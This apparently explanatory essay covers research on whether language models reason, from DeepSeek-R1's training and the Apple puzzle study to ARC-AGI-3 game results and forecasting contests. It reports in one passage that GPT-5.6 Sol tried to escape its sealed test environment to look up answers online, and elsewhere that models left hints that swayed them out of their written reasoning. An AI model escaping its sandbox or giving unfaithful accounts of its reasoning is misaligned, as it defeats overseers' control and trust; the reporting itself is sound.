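This is closer to what workers care about than an exposure score alone, though OpenAI says it is not predicting how many jobs will disappear. The results depend heavily on the answers about people and demand. For example, tutors are in the group that could grow because cheaper tutoring may lead more families to pay for it. That assumes families will want a human tutor who uses AI. If they are content with AI alone, demand for tutors could fall even if families use much more tutoring.

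The last group is there mainly because language models cannot do physical work such as fitting a pipe or replacing a roof. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) scores physical work too, and counts any autonomous machine that senses and acts on its surroundings as a robot. It finds that today's robots can do three quarters of physical tasks, which take up 34 per cent of US working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Warehouse work and driving are highly exposed, but robots can do little nursing or general repair even in a carefully controlled place. Together, robots and language models expose about 80 per cent of working time. Most of the rest involves close dealings with other people or physical skills that robots lack.

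Yet robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 per cent of tasks. Acemoglu's formula includes the share of exposed work worth automating, which he put at 23 per cent for AI but which would be about 1 per cent at most for robots. Anthropic estimates that robots will take 40 years to become competitive on 10 per cent of tasks if their prices keep falling at their past rate.

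## Late 2024 to 2025: Models trained to reason, and the dispute over what they do

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and o1 solved 74 per cent. The accuracy of o1 rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem.

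OpenAI did not publish its training method and showed users only summaries of the chain of thought. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that produced similar scores, which let outsiders study what this kind of training does.

### Rewarding right answers

DeepSeek started with a base model, which is a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how it trained this model by repeating a short cycle 10,400 times:

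1. DeepSeek picks 32 questions whose answers a computer can check.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, with its working first and its answer last.
3. A program rewards each attempt for a correct answer and for putting the working and the answer in the right places.
4. The program compares each attempt with the other 15 at the same question.
5. The training software adjusts the weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

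The comparison in the fourth step uses a simple formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Considering only the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 attempts are correct, each correct one gets only 0.58. A correct attempt therefore gets a larger advantage on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

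Nobody grades the working, but the adjustment applies to the whole attempt, so any step that tends to come before a correct answer, such as checking a result or starting again, becomes more common. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, its answers grew much longer, and it wrote "wait" far more often. In the middle of one algebra problem it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

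The same rule rewards correct answers equally whether the working behind them is sound or faulty. The training therefore directly targets reasoning in the behavioural sense, and it improves reasoning in the process sense only where sound steps make correct answers more likely.

This first model, R1-Zero, produced working that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the released version, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Next it trained the model on about 800,000 examples (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024), including the best of the model's own answers. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded answers that people would find helpful and harmless. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the working easier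 to read but slightly lowered the model's scores.

### Coloured grids and olympiad problems

In December 2024, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, took ARC-AGI-1, François Chollet's test with coloured grids, on which GPT-4o had scored about 5 per cent. A preview version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent when it made six attempts at each puzzle before submitting an answer, and 87.5 per cent when it made 1,024. ARC Prize, which runs the test, first estimated that the smaller run cost about $20 a puzzle, and later that the larger one cost about $4,500 a puzzle. People had solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

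OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles used different rules, so o3 could not have looked up the answers. Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could adapt to new tasks, called the result a genuine advance. He also pointed out that o3 still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. o3 cost too much for most practical uses at the time, but a year later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at under $12 a puzzle.

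The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year and requires full proofs, which a program cannot mark by comparing one number with another. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five problems within the contestants' time limits, but not the sixth. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold. The olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

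A proof earns marks only if its steps are valid, so these results are better evidence of reasoning in the process sense than an AIME score. But the problems are still contest problems, which skilled students can solve in a few hours with known techniques, unlike the research problems that AI systems solved in 2026.

### New ability or better aim

The large gains did not settle whether reinforcement learning had taught the models to solve new problems or only made them more likely to produce solutions they could already write. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after training.

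They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will nearly always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success in 256. Here is an invented example with two problems:

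| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better than the original when each gets one attempt per problem, but far worse when each gets 256. This is because it now solves problem A reliably but no longer solves problem B, which the original solved occasionally.

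Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME, a base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. By contrast, *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the score at every number of attempts.

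With 256 attempts at each problem, a model could get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the answer to about 23 per cent of the problems in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the working by hand. They looked at 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5 per cent of the time, and found that it had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

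In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how reinforcement learning changes small models internally. A short course of training mostly strengthened features linked to layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. Strengthening those features directly in the base model, without training, produced about 80 per cent of the improvement. Much of that improvement came from presenting answers in a form that the marking program could recognise. In another test, the researchers gave a base model 64 attempts at each of 29 problems that it had got wrong and its trained version had got right, and it solved all of them.

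But Du and colleagues also found that longer training improved the accuracy of the answers as well as their format. After 2,000 further steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30 to 41 per cent.

The formula for the advantage helps to explain why the standard recipe adds so little. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, each one's reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problems it can't solve. They gave models a few worked solutions to such problems, written by a stronger model, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, although part of that gain came from the stronger model's help.

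Other researchers got past the obstacle without a teacher. The best-known early reply to Yue and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025), reported that longer reinforcement learning let a model solve puzzles on which its base model did poorly. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues cited *ProRL*'s success with puzzles made of letters, but thought its mixed training data made it hard to tell how models discovered new strategies. For a cleaner test, they adapted Manufactoria, an online game about building factories that sort robots by the pattern of colours on a tape. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in training.

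On one family of these puzzles, the base model failed in all 128 attempts. Sun and colleagues first gave the model partial credit by rewarding programs for each test they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps it still solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles, but then its score rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent as it learned a procedure it could not previously carry out. In related experiments, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, but usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

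A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through standard training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. The losses came from continuing to train on problems that the model could already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all of its latest eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

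So Yue and colleagues were right about the common training methods of early 2025, but their results do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that the training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers can afford far more training.

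The dispute matters less to employers than it seems to. Someone who asks for one answer relies on pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, so raising it from 2 to 90 per cent can make a useless system useful even if it adds no new ability. Multiple attempts help only if something can identify a correct one. Under the rules of the 2024 programming olympiad, a version of OpenAI's o1 scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, but only because the contest's tests showed which programs worked.

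### Four puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple that included Iman Mirzadeh, who had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, published a study of reasoning models called *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles to reduce the risk of contamination, and because they could make them larger without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move. There were four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
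- **Checker jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over one another.
- **River crossing.** Pairs of clients and their bodyguards cross in a small boat, and no client may be with someone else's bodyguard unless their own is there too.
- **Blocks world.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary versions given the same amount of computing power. The ordinary models did better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. The accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large puzzles.

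Two further results made the study famous. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, their chains of thought became shorter, although the models had plenty of room to write more (Willison, 2025, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*). When the team put the solution procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size (Dubach, 2025, *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*). A comment piece in The Guardian (2025) concluded that success with four disks can "seduce you into thinking" that a model has a general solution when it doesn't.

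The Tower of Hanoi shows how much of a collapse comes from the length of the solution alone. To move *n* disks, the solver has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, seven take 127 and ten take 1,023.

Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and one error spoils the attempt. These are its chances of a clean run:

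| Disks | Moves | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

A model's score can fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero even though its accuracy on each move stays the same, so a collapse like this doesn't show that the model has no method.

A constant error rate doesn't fully account for Apple's results, though. With ten disks, Claude often made its first mistake around move 100, which suggests that it got roughly 99 per cent of moves right. At that rate it would have solved only about 73 per cent of five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them, so its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles. It also failed at river crossings with three pairs, usually after about four moves, although the full solution takes only 11. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common online and three-pair crossings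 are probably less so, which means familiarity may have mattered more than length.

### The replies to Apple

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known reply within days, listing the AI model Claude Opus as his co-author. He later said that the piece had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but its main objections are still worth answering.

Lawsen argued that the models had run out of space because they had to print every move. Apple allowed them about 64,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At roughly ten tokens a move, a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk solution about 82,000. The limit therefore rules out a full answer to the largest towers. It could explain failures at eight or ten disks only if the models' working had used up most of the space, but the working was getting shorter.

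The software engineer Sean Goedecke suggested a different reason in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025). When he gave DeepSeek-R1 a large tower, it dismissed writing out more than a thousand moves as impractical in its chain of thought and looked for a shortcut instead. This would explain why the chains of thought got shorter. An employer who needed all the moves still wouldn't have them, but the model would have failed through lack of persistence rather than faulty logic.

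The objection to the river crossings is stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple marked the models wrong for not finding one, so those results should not count. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment that summer using only solvable crossings, and models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The same researchers had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the space problem, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks.

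Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the moves, and they wrote correct ones for fifteen disks. They may have been partly recalling the program, since it is a standard classroom exercise. But a sensible programmer would do the task the same way, and most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand handwritten moves. In November 2025, a team at the technology company Cognizant showed that a system using copies of a small model could solve the twenty-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and took a vote among several copies on each move.

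Apple's study is good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure unaided, even when they were given the steps. But the same models could often write a program for the procedure or carry it out in short stages, so the study does little to show that they did not reason.

### Definitions without understanding

A model can describe what to do and then fail to do it in tasks other than long procedures. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for the same gap in how models use concepts. Vafa had also worked on the model that gave good directions from a bad map of Manhattan.

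Exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so the examiner doesn't have to test everything. Researchers call it *potemkin understanding* when a model passes such a test but then makes mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

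The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example of it a little over a quarter of the time. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. They also often failed when asked to write or edit an example.

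This result concerns the ability to apply a concept, and it weakens any test that asks only for an explanation. The concepts were familiar, and a model could recite their definitions from the web. People also recite definitions they can't apply, as any teacher knows, but the study assumes they do so less often. Only one of the seven models was a reasoning model, so the figures are weak evidence about systems that check their work before answering. An employer can avoid the problem fairly easily by testing a system on the work itself rather than on questions about the work.

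### Looking inside

In all of these tests, researchers infer a model's process from its answers. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace parts of that process directly. They broke the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable ideas, and mapped how they influenced one another.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer, Austin, requires two steps, and the model gave it immediately, without writing out either step. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check that this was the cause, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from the whole question to "Austin" would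 not have produced "Sacramento".

The model had therefore combined two facts through an intermediate step, which is a small amount of reasoning in the process sense. The map also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both association and reasoning on the same question. The researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is hard to say how typical this example is.

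They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One route estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, not the process they had traced.

A chain of thought can give a plausible argument that leaves out the real reason for an answer, even though the model writes it before answering. Another Anthropic team tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

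Written reasoning can omit things and still affect the answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took one model's working on medical calculations, removed any statement of the answer, and gave it to other models. The models then gave the same answer 66 per cent of the time, up from 25 per cent. Some of these shared answers were wrong, so the text led models to unsound conclusions as well as sound ones. A reviewer who finds the working convincing may also accept a wrong answer.

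If a model's written reasoning only sometimes contributes to its answer, pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning may differ only in degree. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that the two are ends of a spectrum, and that a model's position on it depends on how much of the earlier text it needs for the next step. If it needs only the last line or two, it can learn each small step separately and combine steps in orders it has never seen.

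This helps because there are far fewer links between stages than routes through them. Suppose a problem has ten stages, with three possible positions at each stage, and any position can lead to any position at the next. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes but only 9 × 9 = 81 links between neighbouring stages. A model would need tens of thousands of examples to memorise every route, but it could follow them all if it learned the 81 links. In the researchers' experiments, small networks learned more than 95 per cent of the routes after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them.

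Nadgir and colleagues then trained a small language model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some versions rewrote the equation after every operation, while others listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". The versions that rewrote the equation reached higher accuracy from fewer examples, and their correct answers more often came with correct steps. The versions that listed only the operations did no better than a model that gave only the answer.

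But the careful versions were more fragile. When the researchers replaced one operation in five with a random one that a solver could undo, the version that rewrote the equation every time gave 333 correct answers, while the version that never rewrote it gave 473. Errors in the first version's working spread to its answers, whereas the second version's answers depended little on its working. The researchers recommend something in between.

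They found signs of the same structure in larger models. Two versions of Qwen3, with 14 and 32 billion weights, were given only the question and a recent stretch of their own working, less than a tenth of its usual length. The models kept at least 90 per cent of their usual accuracy on grade-school problems and 65 per cent on graduate-level science questions. These results fit step-by-step reasoning, though the science questions evidently depended more on the earlier text. Whether a model reasons may therefore depend on the task and how the model was trained.

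### Whether taking a job requires reasoning

In a June 2025 Vox article responding to the Apple study, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that AI does not have to reason to take someone's job. She thought academics who dismissed the models as shallow mimics were failing to deal with AI's most important effects. She also complained that many summaries of the study left out its acknowledgement that models were getting better at moderately difficult tasks.

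Werdmuller (2026), in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, argues that AI only has to be good enough and cheap enough for someone to decide that replacing a worker is profitable, and he calls that "an entirely human decision".

History supports Piper's basic claim that a machine can replace workers without anyone first settling whether it reasons. Automatic exchanges replaced most telephone operators by responding to dialled digits. But the argument removes only one obstacle to replacement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is consistent with Piper's claim, which concerns what replacement doesn't require rather than what is enough for it.

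Piper's argument is weakest for work with many unusual cases. Suppose an insurance office handles 1,000 claims a week, 950 standard and 50 odd. A system that relies on familiar patterns gets 98 per cent of the standard claims right but only half of the odd ones. If it can tell which claims are odd, it can pass those 50 to a person, and the office needs far fewer staff. If it treats odd claims as standard ones, as GPT-4 did with unfamiliar ciphers, someone may have to check all 1,000. The system doesn't need to reason like a claims handler, but the number of handlers the office keeps depends on whether it can recognise claims that don't fit its usual patterns.

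## 2026: Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

A system that recognises an unfamiliar case still has to work out how to deal with it. Chollet's grid puzzles test a small version of this skill, because each puzzle has its own rule. ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its grids look the same, but the rules have more steps, and people take about five minutes on an average puzzle, up from 30 seconds.

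The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) called the *refinement loop* the main theme of that year's progress. The system proposes a rule, often as a short program, runs it on the example grids, and uses the errors to propose a better one. In the puzzle where a red shape slides until it touches a blue one, the rule "move red down four squares" would fail on the second example. Once a rule reproduces every example, the system applies it to the new grid.

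The loop works because the examples come with answers, so a computer can check each proposal. The company Poetiq built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score from 31 to 54 per cent, but the many attempts raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the competition in December 2026 with a score of 91.25 per cent, and that three other teams scored above 85 per cent. The winning systems can run offline, without access to the companies' largest models.

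These scores are weaker evidence about unfamiliar rules than they would have been in 2019. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 used ARC's scheme for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it, so its training data must have included a lot of ARC material. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. In the 2026 contest, a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 36 per cent on the public leaderboard. A network that small can't have much general knowledge, so practice on one kind of puzzle can evidently raise scores a lot.

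### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and has up to seven actions (five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell). The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The earlier puzzles came with examples, but here the player has to produce them by trying things out.

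In a game called ls20, the player carries a symbol to a target, and the two have to match. The first level is easy enough that pressing keys at random wins about once in 355 tries. In the second, the symbol faces the wrong way, and the player has to find a marker that rotates it. Moving uses energy, and each refuelling station works only once, which a player may discover by going back to an empty one. On the third level, a marker turns an orange symbol blue. By the fifth, the rotation marker moves, so the player has to time their approach to it without running out of energy.

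To work out what a marker does, a player has to infer a concept from their own experiments. The later levels also require applying several of these concepts together.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. On each level, the AI's number of actions is compared with that of roughly the middle-ranked person among those who finished. If that person needed 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. An AI that needs fewer actions than that person can score slightly more than 100 per cent on a level, but not on a whole game.

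Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on, for a total of 21. An AI that finishes only the first three levels, with twice as many actions as people, gets 25 per cent on each of them and 6/21 × 25 per cent, or about 7 per cent, for the whole game. An AI can therefore make some real progress and still get a very low score.

A score of 100 per cent is also higher than an average person would get. ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of the ten testers finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

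### From half a per cent to 100

These scores are for games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a procedure for acting. Between moves, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes in its replies, while the other also keeps the model's private reasoning.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
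| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1 per cent. In the spring, these low scores looked like a failure to reason, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented the findings that way.

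OpenAI looked for the cause in the harness and described two problems in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of that list once the text passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the list could hold at most about 42 grids, but people need about 50 actions for some levels.

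OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead of losing it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI wants its model to look good, but the changes gave Sol no information about the games.

ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at several settings for how long the model thinks. Under the standard harness, moving from medium to maximum effort raised the score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent. With the reasoning kept, Astra scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent at every setting from medium up. Astra probably spent much of the extra thinking under the standard harness repeating work it had already done. The best run with reasoning kept also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

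Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize also noticed that it turned each game into compact symbolic notes, with the mechanics written as logical rules and an invented shorthand for keeping track of the position and planning moves. For ls20, such a note might read "R turns key 90°; need 180°; so R twice, then goal". (This example is made up.)

A model's notes are better evidence of how it reached its moves than an explanation it gives afterwards, because under the standard harness they are the only part of its earlier thinking it can still use. If it acts correctly on a rule that the current grid doesn't show, it must have got the rule from its notes or worked it out again from the list of past moves. A system that had only memorised answers to other games couldn't do either.

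### Rules written as a program

Some researchers built harnesses that do more than preserve memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had the model write its theory of each game as a program that predicts the next grid. The harness, also called Schema, then supports four steps:

1. The model writes or revises the program.
2. The harness replays every past move and reports where the program's prediction was wrong.
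3. The model sets a target, and the harness searches inside the program for a series of moves that reaches it.
4. The harness carries out the moves one at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

On the third level of ls20, the program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. In a replay, the program accounted for 138 of the 139 moves so far. The model added a rule for the colour marker, and the new program accounted for all 139. A search then found a 15-move route to the end of the level without using any actions in the real game.

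With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2 per cent on the 25 public games. The same model scored 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where it could already keep notes and run programs. To find out which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time, using an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the ten games that take people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
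|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check on predictions during play | 52.4% |

Two of the failures show how the missing skills differ. Without the check during play, the model's program treated refuelling stations in ls20 as reusable. The model continued for 42 actions after the game first departed from the program's predictions, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Without the search, the model planned badly even though its program captured the rules well enough. It reached the fifth level with a program that had correctly predicted all 252 moves it was tested on, but took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the full system.

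### Whose ability it is

These results may mean that the models could already infer rules and only lacked memory. The evidence from OpenAI and ARC Prize supports this, because letting a model keep its own reasoning between moves gives it no new facts or methods. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only brief notes would also play badly.

Memory doesn't explain the whole difference Schema made, though. Fable 5 could keep notes in Claude Code and still fell 40 points short. Schema also makes it easy to test a theory against all the evidence, and it stops a plan when a prediction fails. The harness's designers supplied these habits of good reasoning, so it is fair to credit that part of the performance to the combined system.

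A harness can also contain the answer to a particular kind of game. In early testing, researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. ARC Prize therefore keeps special harnesses off its official leaderboard and does not accept scores on the public games, which are easier, as a measure of general progress.

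Later models needed less of this help. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), describes a test that the developer Jeremy Berman ran in August. He gave Claude Opus 5 a plain programming environment, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened, but no code or carefully designed prompts for the games. Without being told to, Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, including working simulators of nine games, and it scored 96.2 per cent on the public set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7 per cent in the same environment, and in 7 of its 25 sessions it tried to escape the sealed environment to find answers online.

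Models can also learn a game's rules without writing programs. *VISTA* (He, 2026) gave Opus 5 an exact visual record of everything it had seen, to consult as it reasoned. The model's score on the public games rose from 40.7 to 100 per cent, with 57 per cent fewer actions than first-time players. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6 per cent, had found earlier in the year that hand-built tools made its system worse. Tufa Labs credited its gains to better models and the use of images.

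The models may also have become familiar with this kind of game. The standard scores jumped with Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose training data runs past the launch of ARC-AGI-3, according to dates that Zeng and colleagues collected. But familiarity cannot be the main explanation for Fable 5's scores, because its training data ends in January 2026, before nearly all the public games came out. It also cannot explain Astra's results on DiG-bench, a set of text games published in August, four months after Astra's training data ends.

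In one DiG-bench game, the player asks whether strings of letters satisfy a hidden rule, then classifies new strings, losing a life for each mistake. This is much like working out what "velled" means, except that the player chooses the examples. Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort with a basic harness, and all 21 with Schema. Together with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, this is strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can infer new rules from a small number of experiments. The harness still affects how many experiments they need and how well they use what they find.

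An employer uses the model and its surrounding software together, so it matters less which one produced the result. But a capable model can look useless in a trial if the software around it is poor. Mistakes are also easier to notice and correct in the games than in most workplaces, because the games respond at once and let the player restart a level. A delivery coordinator who misjudges an unwritten rule about an important customer may not find out for months, and has no way to start over.

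### Questions about the future

Forecasting avoids the problem of memorised answers because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. AFP and the Hindustan Times reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines.

Luck can decide a single contest, so a comparison over many questions is more informative. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025, their lead had been about 20 points. On the logarithmic scale that Metaculus uses for such comparisons, a lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22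 per cent more probability than the bots did. A lead of 0.26 points means about a quarter of one per cent more.

Good forecasting involves weighing incomplete evidence, so the tie supports the view that these systems reason in the behavioural sense. But most forecasting questions are new cases of a familiar kind, such as whether a government will fall or a price will rise. Much of the skill is knowing how often such things happen, which a model can learn from its training data. Bots can also draw on other people's published forecasts. These contests rule out memorised answers, but they test unfamiliar concepts much less than the games do.

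### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long argued that training on text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in 2024 he estimated that the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry about ten bytes a second each. By that estimate, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest models of the time. LeCun thinks people get most of their knowledge of the world from this kind of experience, and that an intelligent system needs lasting memory, the ability to plan, and a model of the world that predicts the results of its actions.

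The comparison of bytes is weak by itself, because much of what the eye sends is nearly the same from one moment to the next, and people blind from birth grow up just as intelligent without any of it. The claim about what an intelligent system needs is more interesting, and the games are directly relevant to it.

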